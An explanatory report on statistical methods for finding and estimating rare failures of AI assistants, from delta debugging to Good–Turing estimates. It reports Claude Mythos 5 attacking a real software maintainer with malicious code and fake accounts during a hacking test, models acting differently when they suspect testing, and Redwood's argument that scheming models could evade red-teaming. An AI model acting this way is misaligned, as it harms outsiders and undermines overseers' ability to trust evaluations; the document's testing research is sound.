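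The team can use early results to decide how to spend the held-back tests. Suppose 100 search tests produce 30 failures of two new kinds, while 100 array tests produce six failures of four new kinds. If the developers need many examples of one failure to train the model to avoid it, they should continue the search. If they want a list of different problems to fix, the array finds twice as many kinds in the same number of tests and leaves far fewer failures to read.

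Besides calls to the assistant, a search needs a model to write each request and another to score each reply, and it finds more failures for people to check. *STELLAR* compared methods by time, which includes the writing and scoring, while Wan and Wang counted calls to the models under test. A team should budget in whatever it will run out of first. For a small team with a fast model, that is likely to be reading time. Even if its software can generate thousands of replies, the team can read only 400 in 20 hours at three minutes each.

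The 150 ordinary requests belong in the plan even though most of the replies will be fine, because the other tests mostly look for failures that somebody has defined in advance. Wan and Wang counted wrong or wordy answers, and the *STELLAR* researchers counted replies with low scores for relevance, directness and a few other qualities. A broad score like that can still lead to surprises. The *STELLAR* researchers grouped the failures of BMW's navigation assistant and found two types that the company's expert had not seen in earlier testing, but a person had to read the replies to recognise what had gone wrong. In one type, the assistant told drivers to apply the filter "payment:card", a technical instruction never meant for them.

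## Checking what caused a finding

After a failed test, a team has one input and one bad reply. Suppose the railway assistant promised double the fare to a passenger who asked for a refund in Welsh slang, with a voice note, in the fifth message of a conversation. That one reply is no evidence that the combination of Welsh and a voice note caused the promise, even though the combination is the oddest thing about the request.

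Six checks can settle most of the question. The cheap ones come first, since any of them may end the investigation.

| Check | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|
| Repeat the test | Treating a very rare reply as typical |
| Have a person verify the verdict | Trusting a judge that was wrong |
| Remove factors one at a time | Blaming an irrelevant detail |
| Run matched controls | Blaming a combination for what one factor does alone |
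| Try natural variants | Generalising from one odd wording |
| Count such inputs in the logs | Misjudging how often users will meet the failure |

### Repeating the failure

The run that revealed the failure shouldn't count towards the repeat rate, because the team picked it for having failed. If a team runs 1,000 prompts once each and every prompt has a 1% failure rate, it will find about ten failures. Each of those ten prompts has failed in 100% of its runs so far, but most of them wouldn't fail again in 20 repeats.

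Running a prompt 20 more times without a failure doesn't prove that the original failure was a fluke, since a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs.

A majority vote is a poor way to summarise the repeats. When Duan and colleagues tested commercial models on questions about images, they ran each input five more times and counted it as wrong if at least three of the new answers were wrong. This rule works when answers seldom vary. But a chatbot failure that occurs in 30% of runs would pass the test only 16% of the time, so a team using the rule would discard most such failures.

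Wan and Wang repeated all 2,209 interaction failures they had found in the two Qwen models, and about 90% recurred. They also repeated an equal number of tests that had passed on the same questions. Of these matched controls, 0.27% failed for one model and 0.64% for the other. If the failures had been mostly noise, the two groups would have had much more similar failure rates when repeated.

The list of failing combinations is less stable than these percentages suggest, because passing tests outnumbered failures by about 55 to one on the affected Qwen2.5-VL questions. If the controls were typical, their 0.27% flip rate would add roughly 160 new failures in a full rerun, while 113 old ones would disappear. The list of affected questions is more stable, because 151 of that model's 155 failed again on at least one combination.

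### Verifying the verdict

A judge that misreads a reply once will often misread it again, so a high repeat rate doesn't confirm the verdict. Someone has to read the request and the reply. It helps if that person decides what a correct reply would be before seeing the actual one. Duan and colleagues set up both their automatic judge and their human raters this way.

This step matters because altering an input can change the correct answer. In about 15% of the apparent failures that Duan and colleagues checked, the model's answer had changed because the correct answer had changed. Sometimes the correct answer changed only when both alterations were present. With the railway assistant, for example, a passenger might type a request for a refund on "my ticket" and mention in the voice note that they bought two, so the correct refund would be twice the fare.

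Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures by hand and upheld 57, or 80%. Of the other 14, six were disputes over synonyms, reference answers or format, four were answers the judge should have accepted, and four involved a problem with the input or its eligibility for the test. They did the reviewing themselves, which is a weakness. But they chose the most fragile cases, questions that had failed on only one of the 400 combinations, so 80% is probably a low estimate for the whole set. Even if all 14 were mistakes, the share of affected questions across the two Qwen models would fall only from 27% to 26%.

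### Shrinking the input

Next, the team removes the factors that don't matter. If the list of factors is short, the team can set one factor at a time back to an ordinary value, such as plain language instead of slang, or the first message instead of the fifth. If the failure rate stays near 30%, that factor probably isn't needed. This method can mislead when either of two factors is enough to cause the failure, because removing one leaves the other in place, so both seem unnecessary.

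Long inputs have too many parts for this. Delta debugging, an algorithm that Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) described in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, shrinks them automatically:

1. Split the failing input into two halves and test each one.
2. If a half still fails, discard the other half and start again with the smaller input.
3. If neither fails, split the input into smaller pieces. Test each piece alone, and test the input with each piece removed.
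4. Keep any smaller input that still fails, and continue until removing any single remaining part makes the failure disappear.

Zeller's preprint, *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, demonstrates its algorithm on an input with eight parts, of which the first, seventh and eighth are all needed for the failure. Neither half contains all three, so the algorithm moves on to quarters. The failure still occurs without parts 3 and 4, so the algorithm discards them. It then discards parts 5 and 6, followed by part 2. This takes 19 different tests, while trying every subset would take over 250. In a case study on the Mozilla web browser, the method reduced a crash-causing sequence of 95 user actions to three, and a web page of 896 lines to one line.

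The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single part makes the failure disappear. A smaller failing input may still exist. For instance, deleting one bracket of a pair from a computer program can stop it from running at all, so the algorithm keeps both brackets, even if the failure would still occur with both removed.

Chatbots cause two further problems. First, half a request may make no sense, and the reply is then weak evidence about the original failure. Zeller allows for this with a third test result, "unresolved", after which the algorithm tries other pieces. Second, the same input can get different replies. A fragment that triggers the failure 30% of the time will pass a single run 70% of the time, and the algorithm will then keep text it could have removed. If irrelevant fragments fail 2% of the time, the algorithm will occasionally narrow its search to one of those instead.

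Repeating each test makes both errors less likely. Suppose the team runs every fragment 15 times and counts it as failing if at least two replies are bad. The team will then correctly count a fragment with a 30% failure rate as failing about 96% of the time, and one with a 2% rate as passing about as often. Zeller's 19 tests would become 285 runs. At least one wrong verdict is still fairly likely across 19 tests, so the team should run the final, shortened input again before relying on it.

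### Locating arrays

Delta debugging starts after a failure. A locating array is a set of tests that a team plans in advance, so that the pattern of passes and failures identifies the responsible combination. An ordinary covering array often can't do this. Five tests were enough to cover every pair of the four yes-or-no chatbot factors (file attached, not in English, asks for code, long conversation), but some results would leave several suspects:

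| Tests that fail | Pairs that could be responsible |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | File attached and not in English |
| 3 only | English with a file, with a request for code, or with a long conversation |
| 1 only | Any of the six pairs of "no" values |

The first row identifies one pair because no other pair appears in exactly those two tests. In a locating array for pairs, no two pairs appear in exactly the same tests. The team can turn the five tests into a locating array by adding the reverse of each, with every yes changed to no and every no to yes. Each of the 24 pairs then appears in a different set of the ten tests.

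This guarantee assumes that exactly one pair is responsible and that it fails every time. If the responsible pair fails 30% of the time and everything else fails 2% of the time, nine runs of each test will usually reveal the pair, but at least one of the seven unrelated tests will also fail in about 72% of such campaigns. For a chatbot, a locating array is therefore better at narrowing the list of possible causes than at confirming one, which requires the team to compare failure rates.

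### The interaction contrast

Suppose the team now suspects Welsh and the voice note. It writes refund requests in four versions that differ only in those two factors, and measures these failure rates:

| | Typed message only | With a voice note |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | 2% | 4% |
| **Welsh** | 3% | 30% |

The interaction contrast is the failure rate with both factors, minus the two single-factor rates, plus the baseline rate:

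30% − 3% − 4% + 2% = 25 percentage points

We add the baseline back because subtracting both single-factor rates removes it twice. Welsh alone adds one percentage point to the 2% baseline and the voice note alone adds two, so if the effects added up, the combination would fail 5% of the time. It fails 30% of the time, 25 points more.

The team should report all four rates as well as the contrast, because whether the factors interact can depend on whether their effects are expected to add or multiply. If the rates were 2%, 10%, 10% and 50%, the contrast would be 32 points, which is an interaction if effects are expected to add. But each factor alone would multiply the failure rate by five, and the two together by 25, so there would be no interaction if effects are expected to multiply. The Welsh example shows an interaction either way, since multiplying the two effects would predict a rate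 of 6%, far below the example's 30%.

Duan and colleagues calculate a similar contrast from the model's internal scores for its possible answers. Suppose a model scores the right answer 5 points above the wrong one, and this lead falls to 2 when only the photograph is altered and to 2.5 when only the question is reworded. If the two effects add, the lead with both changes is 2 + 2.5 − 5 = −0.5, so the wrong answer scores higher. The model then fails only when both changes are present, even though neither change alters the effect of the other.

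About 83% of the roughly 85,000 joint failures they could classify were of this additive kind. They call only the other 17% "interaction failures", which is a narrower definition than any case where the model fails with both changes but passes with each alone. The distinction could matter for repairs, because making the model more robust to either change might be enough to fix an additive failure.

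### Making the controls match

The contrast is reliable only if the controls are well matched. All four versions should use the same story about the late train, changed only by translation and recording. They also need to go through the same processing steps. Duan and colleagues altered photographs with a program that also degraded them slightly, and this degradation alone changed the models' answers to 4% to 9% of questions. They therefore put the photographs in every control through the same program.

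If software transcribes voice notes before the assistant reads them, the transcript is a similar hidden factor. The team could test this by pasting the Welsh transcript into a typed message. If the failure rate is still near 30%, the cause is probably the text of the transcript, perhaps its errors, rather than the sound file. A developer would then look at the transcription software first.

### Uncertainty and repeated sampling

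The measured rates are estimates. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the contrast is

√(Σ p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the failure rate in each of the four cells and n is the number of runs per cell. Roughly 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. For the Welsh example:

| Runs per cell | Approximate 95% range for the contrast |
|---|---|
| 25 | 4 to 46 points |
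| 100 | 14 to 36 points |
| 400 | 20 to 30 points |

The first row is especially rough because 25 runs at a 2% failure rate will usually include no failures. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 30% cell, so extra runs help most there.

These ranges assume a new wording for each run. Running ten wordings ten times each may give a much less precise estimate. If three wordings always fail and seven never do, the standard error of the 30% failure rate is about 14 points instead of 5. Duan and colleagues, like Wan and Wang, allow for this by treating each photograph, rather than each test, as the unit when they calculate uncertainty.

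Testing until the result looks convincing and then stopping is also risky, because chance will eventually produce a convincing result. A safer rule is to stop when the estimate reaches a precision chosen in advance. The UK AI Security Institute's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists a free tool called optstop that allocates more runs where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

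### Natural variants and frequency in use

The prompts so far came from testers or from a search, and real passengers may phrase things differently. The team could ask ten Welsh speakers to record their own refund requests without showing them the original prompt. If the failure rate drops from 30% to 3%, the finding is about the original prompt's peculiar wording. The failure may still deserve a fix, but "Welsh voice notes cause excessive refunds" would be the wrong description.

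The last check is to count such requests in the logs. Suppose that among 10 million requests, 500 are refund requests in Welsh with a voice note, and 500,000 are refund requests in typed English. At the measured rates, the first group would lead to about 150 excessive promises and the second to about 10,000.

The investigation found unexpected behaviour on two inputs. The Welsh voice note is rare, and the comparison suggests that the combination caused most of its failures. The ordinary refund request is common, and the team found the problem there only because it ran a control. If a reader had judged the promised refund correct, the voice note would be a rare input handled as expected. If the company served mostly Welsh speakers who often sent voice notes, the same failure would be on a common input.

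Counting is harder when nobody can search the logs by factor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because the model presumably had no way to reach an outside system in most of those transcripts.

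### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

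In its written reasoning, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggested that the model attacked them because it lacked the information that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which the Institute published in October.

The researchers went back to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code and had it summarise its work, as such systems routinely do during long tasks. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then continued from the edited summary. Another program simulated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.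 In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, the model usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking at the same rate. With all 16, it continued in all 25 runs, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. Missing information about the target therefore can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 runs, so an explicit prohibition greatly reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

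The result for other models depended on the question, so a team that asked only one might have reported a different finding. When asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison often said yes and attacked anyway. Only three showed a clear gap between their answers and actions when they were asked just whether the maintainer was real.

The Institute also ran the natural-variants check on a large scale to see whether the original transcript was a special case. It built 100 varied scenarios, each a hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four other models in 0.3% to 8%. Two models never did. These results rule out a quirk of one transcript or one model.

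Other explanations remain open. The replays were simulations, and some models mentioned this in their reasoning. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often but also suspected more often that they were in a test of their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. Every run had the safeguards against hacking turned off and began from a summary of earlier work, so the experiments don't show how much either factor contributed.

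### What to record

A report on a finding needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and judge how much it matters. For the Welsh refund, five entries would do most of that work:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Factor values | Refund request, Welsh, voice note; plain style, first message, no account |
| Reference set | 10 million requests from the company's own logs |
| Prior expectation | "The assistant never offers a refund larger than the fare", written before testing |
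| Repeat rate | 30 of 100 new wordings; 2, 3 and 4 of 100 in the controls |
| Frequency in use | 500 requests, or about 150 expected failures |

Published red-teaming exercises rarely follow a common format. The six that Feffer and colleagues compared had different aims and disclosed different things. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also describes a field with no agreed scope, structure or criteria for assessing results. It adds that most testing is in English and concentrates on the model rather than the product around it. If a report doesn't state the language and the system tested, readers can't recover those factor values. A failure that depends on transcription software, for example, might never appear in a test of the model alone.

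Research papers tend to fill in the first four entries better than the last one, frequency. Wan and Wang list every alteration and its strength, the source of their questions, the rule for a correct answer and the repeat rates. But their reference set is a library of altered test questions, so it can't show how often users send a blurred photograph with a misspelt question. Järviniemi and colleagues give the number of runs in each condition and the text of the edited summary, and say that their results may not apply beyond hacking exercises. Outside researchers usually can't fill in the frequency entry, because only the company that runs the service has the logs.

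Some details are dangerous or private, such as a working jailbreak or the name of the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted. The Institute published redacted excerpts, let a few researchers at the Institute and Anthropic read the full transcripts, and arranged to share them with METR, an independent evaluation group. A company could handle its most harmful prompts the same way and still publish the factor values and failure rates.

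## Estimating what the tests missed

A team that has checked its findings still has to estimate what it didn't find. Suppose the railway team tests 20,000 requests, drawn at random from its logs, and judges every reply. It could then report three different numbers:

| Quantity | Result | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of factor values not yet covered | 12 of 533 | Whether the assistant fails on those pairs, and how many passengers use them |
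| Probability of an excessive refund | No cases, so probably below 0.015% | Every other kind of failure |
| Probability that the next request reveals a new kind of failure | About 0.04% | Further failures of the kinds already seen |

None of these can replace another. The assistant might handle all 12 untested pairs correctly. A team could also cover all 533 pairs and still miss a refund error that occurs in one request in 50,000. A low rate of excessive refunds doesn't show how the assistant handles child tickets for harps. If the assistant gave every tenth passenger the wrong platform but made no other mistakes, the team would have no chance of finding a new kind of failure after seeing the first wrong platform, but 10% of replies would still be wrong.

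### The rule of three

The earlier calculation of how many runs will reveal a failure also works in reverse. If n independent tests all pass, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which that had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 20,000 tests, the bound is 3/20,000, or 0.015%. In 10 million similar requests, that would mean up to 1,500 failures.

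The 1,500 is an upper bound at 95% confidence, and the true number could be zero. If the failure rate were above 0.015%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of all 20,000 tests coming back clean. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million requests, the team would need 30 million clean tests.

The bound changes if the tests went slightly differently:

| Result of 20,000 tests | Upper bound | Failures in 10 million requests |
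|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| One failure | 0.024% | 2,400 |
| No failures, but the judge detects only 90% of them | 0.017% | 1,700 |
| No failures, but the team ran 2,000 prompts ten times each, and a prompt either always fails or never does | 0.15% | 15,000 |

In the last row, the repeats add no information, so the team really has only 2,000 tests.

The tests also have to resemble ordinary use. A bound based on tests from a covering array applies to requests chosen in the same way, which contain far more odd combinations than real traffic does. Even tests based on real traffic can differ from actual use. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by having it answer real messages from earlier ChatGPT conversations. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in use, but calculator hacking was about 21 times more common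 than the 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses they predicted. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have removed.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A test run with no failures doesn't show whether a prompt has a 1% or a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a given behaviour. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities for a small set of prompts and used the largest ones to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

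They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring prompts. To forecast the level that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

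ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

| One prompt in | −log p | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% | forecast |

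In this example, a team that tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failures. Yet the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to cause a failure about once in 50 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. In most experiments, the behaviour they tested for was writing one particular sentence of instructions, because calculating its probability takes little compute. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

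On average, the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The main method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

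The researchers also forecast how likely a model was to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that gained it power, kept it running or copied it elsewhere. They varied the instructions that gave the model a job, such as health assistant. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A forecast would be most useful when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

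The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. A popular chatbot answers billions of requests, so a developer would often have to extrapolate further than anyone has checked. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and it works only for a behaviour that somebody has already named.

### Making rare outputs easier to sample

Measuring a small elicitation probability by repetition is slow. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable wording, and at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each.

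They reduced the number of samples with a standard statistical method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, collected replies from this unsafe version, and corrected for how much more likely it was to write them:

estimate = average of (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model) × h,

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one in ten under the unsafe version. About 50 of 500 samples will be harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In the experiments, this method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

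These estimates were very sensitive to wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million. The highest estimate among 25 rewordings, none meant as an attack, was 28%. A team that measures one wording precisely may therefore learn little about how the model responds to that type of request.

Angell and colleagues then repeated part of the earlier forecasting work, using their direct estimates instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. From about 2,300 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the chance that the worst of about 5,400 others would exceed a given level. This supports the general approach but doesn't test long-range extrapolation, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large. They also split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both sets.

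The unsafe version requires access to the model's internals, but Eshra and colleagues need only the model's replies. They reach rare responses in stages. To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce at least 6,000 tokens, they started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% that drew the longest replies. They made variations on those prompts that still drew long replies, kept the top 10% again, and repeated this once more. About 23% of the final set reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or roughly one in 4,300. This took 3,700 calls, and the same number of random prompts would have produced fewer than one such reply on average. The researchers checked the method against ordinary sampling only for more common events and make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer ones.

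### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling and sampling in stages both have to produce some of the rare replies they measure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mainly theoretical research group, wanted a method that could work without producing any. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two approaches on a deliberately simple problem, which is to estimate how often a small model will predict a particular word fragment next when given random text of some type, such as code ending in a colon.

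The researchers used models with one, two and four layers, eight types of text, and 256 target fragments for each type. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run a model about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have found nothing.

One approach was importance sampling, applied this time to the inputs. The program samples input text more often if it makes the target more likely, then corrects for the oversampling. The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs ordinary random inputs, records the model's internal activity just before the output, and fits a probability distribution to it. It then calculates how often that distribution would produce the target, even if no recorded input did. The better of two versions splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 records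 become a million artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling was more accurate in ARC's comparison, but it has to find an input that triggers the output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the full paper on these experiments, describes this as at least as hard as searching for an attack. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

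*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) retested these methods on the same models and targets. ARC had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for those outputs.

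Parulekar and Liu added a method that moves through the model's internal activity in stages. Its estimates were closest to the truth on average, although its errors varied more from one target to another. It usually did best when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, ARC's activation extrapolation did better because it mostly overestimated. ARC's method might therefore suit a developer worried about a catastrophe better than one who has to investigate every alarm.

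None of this yet applies to long replies from large models. Extrapolating a probability also doesn't produce a failing example for developers to study. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like.

### Counting kinds of failure seen once

The methods so far estimate the probability of a failure that somebody has defined. Ecologists who survey insects in a rainforest have a different problem, because they want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods for estimating that number to software testing, treating each test as a captured insect and each kind of behaviour as a species.

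The simplest of these methods is the Good–Turing estimate:

probability that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of tests. Suppose people read the replies to 1,000 ordinary railway requests and find these failures:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Promises too large a refund | 12 |
| Uses an old timetable | 7 |
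| Replies in the wrong language | 2 |
| Answers in rhyme | 1 |
| Sells a child ticket for a harp | 1 |
| Invents a station | 1 |

Three kinds appeared exactly once in the 1,000 tests, so the chance that the next request reveals a new kind is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. This estimate comes from leaving out each test in turn and treating it as the next one. The omitted test would have revealed a new kind only if its kind appeared in no other test, which is true of three tests.

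A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen kinds as f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Here that gives 9/2, so four or five kinds may be missing.

Böhme tried both estimates on a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL, testing a program that reads images. Böhme treated each path through the program as a kind and counted crashing inputs separately. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal something new was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, so these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause one.

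The estimates of the total number of paths were less stable. The total estimated from Böhme's figures was about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. The fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was too low.

The formal guarantee for a Good–Turing estimate is also weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a result under which, with 95% confidence, the error is at most

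1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(80) / n).

The guaranteed margin of error for the Good–Turing estimate is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 tests and about 3.6 for 20,000. If 20,000 tests find no failures, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.015%, but only for one kind of failure chosen in advance. The Good–Turing margin is wider because it has to hold for any number of unseen kinds, however rare each one is. Typical errors are smaller than this worst case.

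Another option is to put a limit on how common any one new kind of misbehaviour could be. Williams and colleagues did this for about 700,000 GPT-5.4 responses, in which their audit found no new kinds. They assumed that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the audit would very probably have found any kind that occurred in 0.00286% of responses or more.

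That threshold is nearly seven times higher than 3/700,000, the rule-of-three bound, mainly because a kind had to appear ten times rather than once. It also applies to each kind separately. If there were 1,000 new kinds, each a tenth as common as the threshold, the audit would probably miss them all, although together they would affect about 2,000 of the 700,000 responses.

### What search and a narrow oracle do to the estimate

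The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. A model-guided search breaks this assumption because each result affects the next test. If the search settles on refund requests, it will produce the same failure hundreds of times and few other kinds exactly once, so the estimate will be too low for ordinary requests. A search that rewards novelty can make it too high. In both cases, the estimate applies to the inputs generated by that search rather than to the requests passengers make.

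AFL changes its inputs in response to what it finds, which made one of Böhme's forecasts too low. After ten minutes, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most forecasts were within one percentage point, and this kind of error mattered less later in the run. Böhme also warns that all the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

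More tests can't correct for a narrow oracle. If the judge checks only refunds, all three kinds seen once disappear from the table, and the estimate falls from 0.3% to zero even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The result also depends on how finely people divide failures into kinds. If they put the rhyme and the wrong language under "wrong style", only two kinds are left that were seen once, and the estimate drops to 0.2%. A team should write down its rule for sorting failures before it compares two versions of a system.

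### Deciding when to stop

Ordinary confidence bounds are also unreliable if a team keeps checking its results and stops when they look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound that stays valid however often the team checks.

Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose the team wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%, and starts with one imaginary dollar. In a simple version, each test that reveals nothing new multiplies the money by 1.1, and each test that reveals a new kind multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance were 10% or more, the money would not grow on average, and it would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The team can therefore stop when the money reaches $20. If no test reveals a new kind of failure, that takes 32 tests, slightly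 more than the 29 needed if the team had fixed the number in advance.

Early tests usually reveal many new kinds, which would wipe out the money, so the full method spreads its bets over many starting points and bet sizes.

The researchers tried it on records of coding agents at work. A language model sorted the failures, which came from at most 1,033 sessions, into 538 kinds, so most kinds were rare. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. This is a weak assurance for so many sessions, since only about a fifth of them were suspected failures.

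The method can also adjust for some of the problems described above. If testers choose Welsh requests ten times as often as passengers send them, each new failure in Welsh counts as a tenth of a failure. Testers need to know these ratios, which they usually don't for requests written by a model-guided search. If a cheap judge labels most of the sessions and people check only some, the human labels needed fall from 3,045 to 896, but the sessions needed rise to 8,943.

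### Redwood Research's argument about scheming

The statistical methods assume that testing a system doesn't change how it behaves. That assumption fails if a model is scheming, meaning it deliberately works against its developers' safety measures. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that searching for bad behaviour may show that a model is scheming but is unlikely to show convincingly that it isn't.

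The essay expresses this with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely a clean result would be from an honest model than from a scheming one. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that its model is scheming:

| Bayes factor of a clean result | Remaining chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 1.2% |

The essay sets a target factor of about 20. A method that gives the right answer 90% of the time provides a factor of only 9. The author doubts that behavioural red teaming would do even that well and finds a factor of 2 more plausible.

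A scheming model might misbehave only when it is sure the situation is real. For example, it might wait for a very long record of work that includes research papers and software from after its release. Testers would find such a record very hard to fake without leaving some clue.

Alternatively, the model could misbehave at random on a tiny share of inputs, even if it can't tell tests from real requests. Suppose it does so once per million requests, and the developer runs 10,000 tests before 10 million real requests. The tests have about a 1% chance of catching the misbehaviour, which would occur about ten times in use. The rule of three still holds, but after 10,000 tests with no failures, its upper bound is 3,000 failures in 10 million requests, which is far too loose to help.

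A strong enough search can make almost any current model behave badly, so a bad reply might come from a scheming model or a confused one. If the search finds nothing, the developer still doesn't know whether the search would have caught a scheming model. The developer can also interpret ambiguous results in its own favour.

### How strong the argument is

Results from deployment simulation weaken the claim that models can easily recognise tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates for simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

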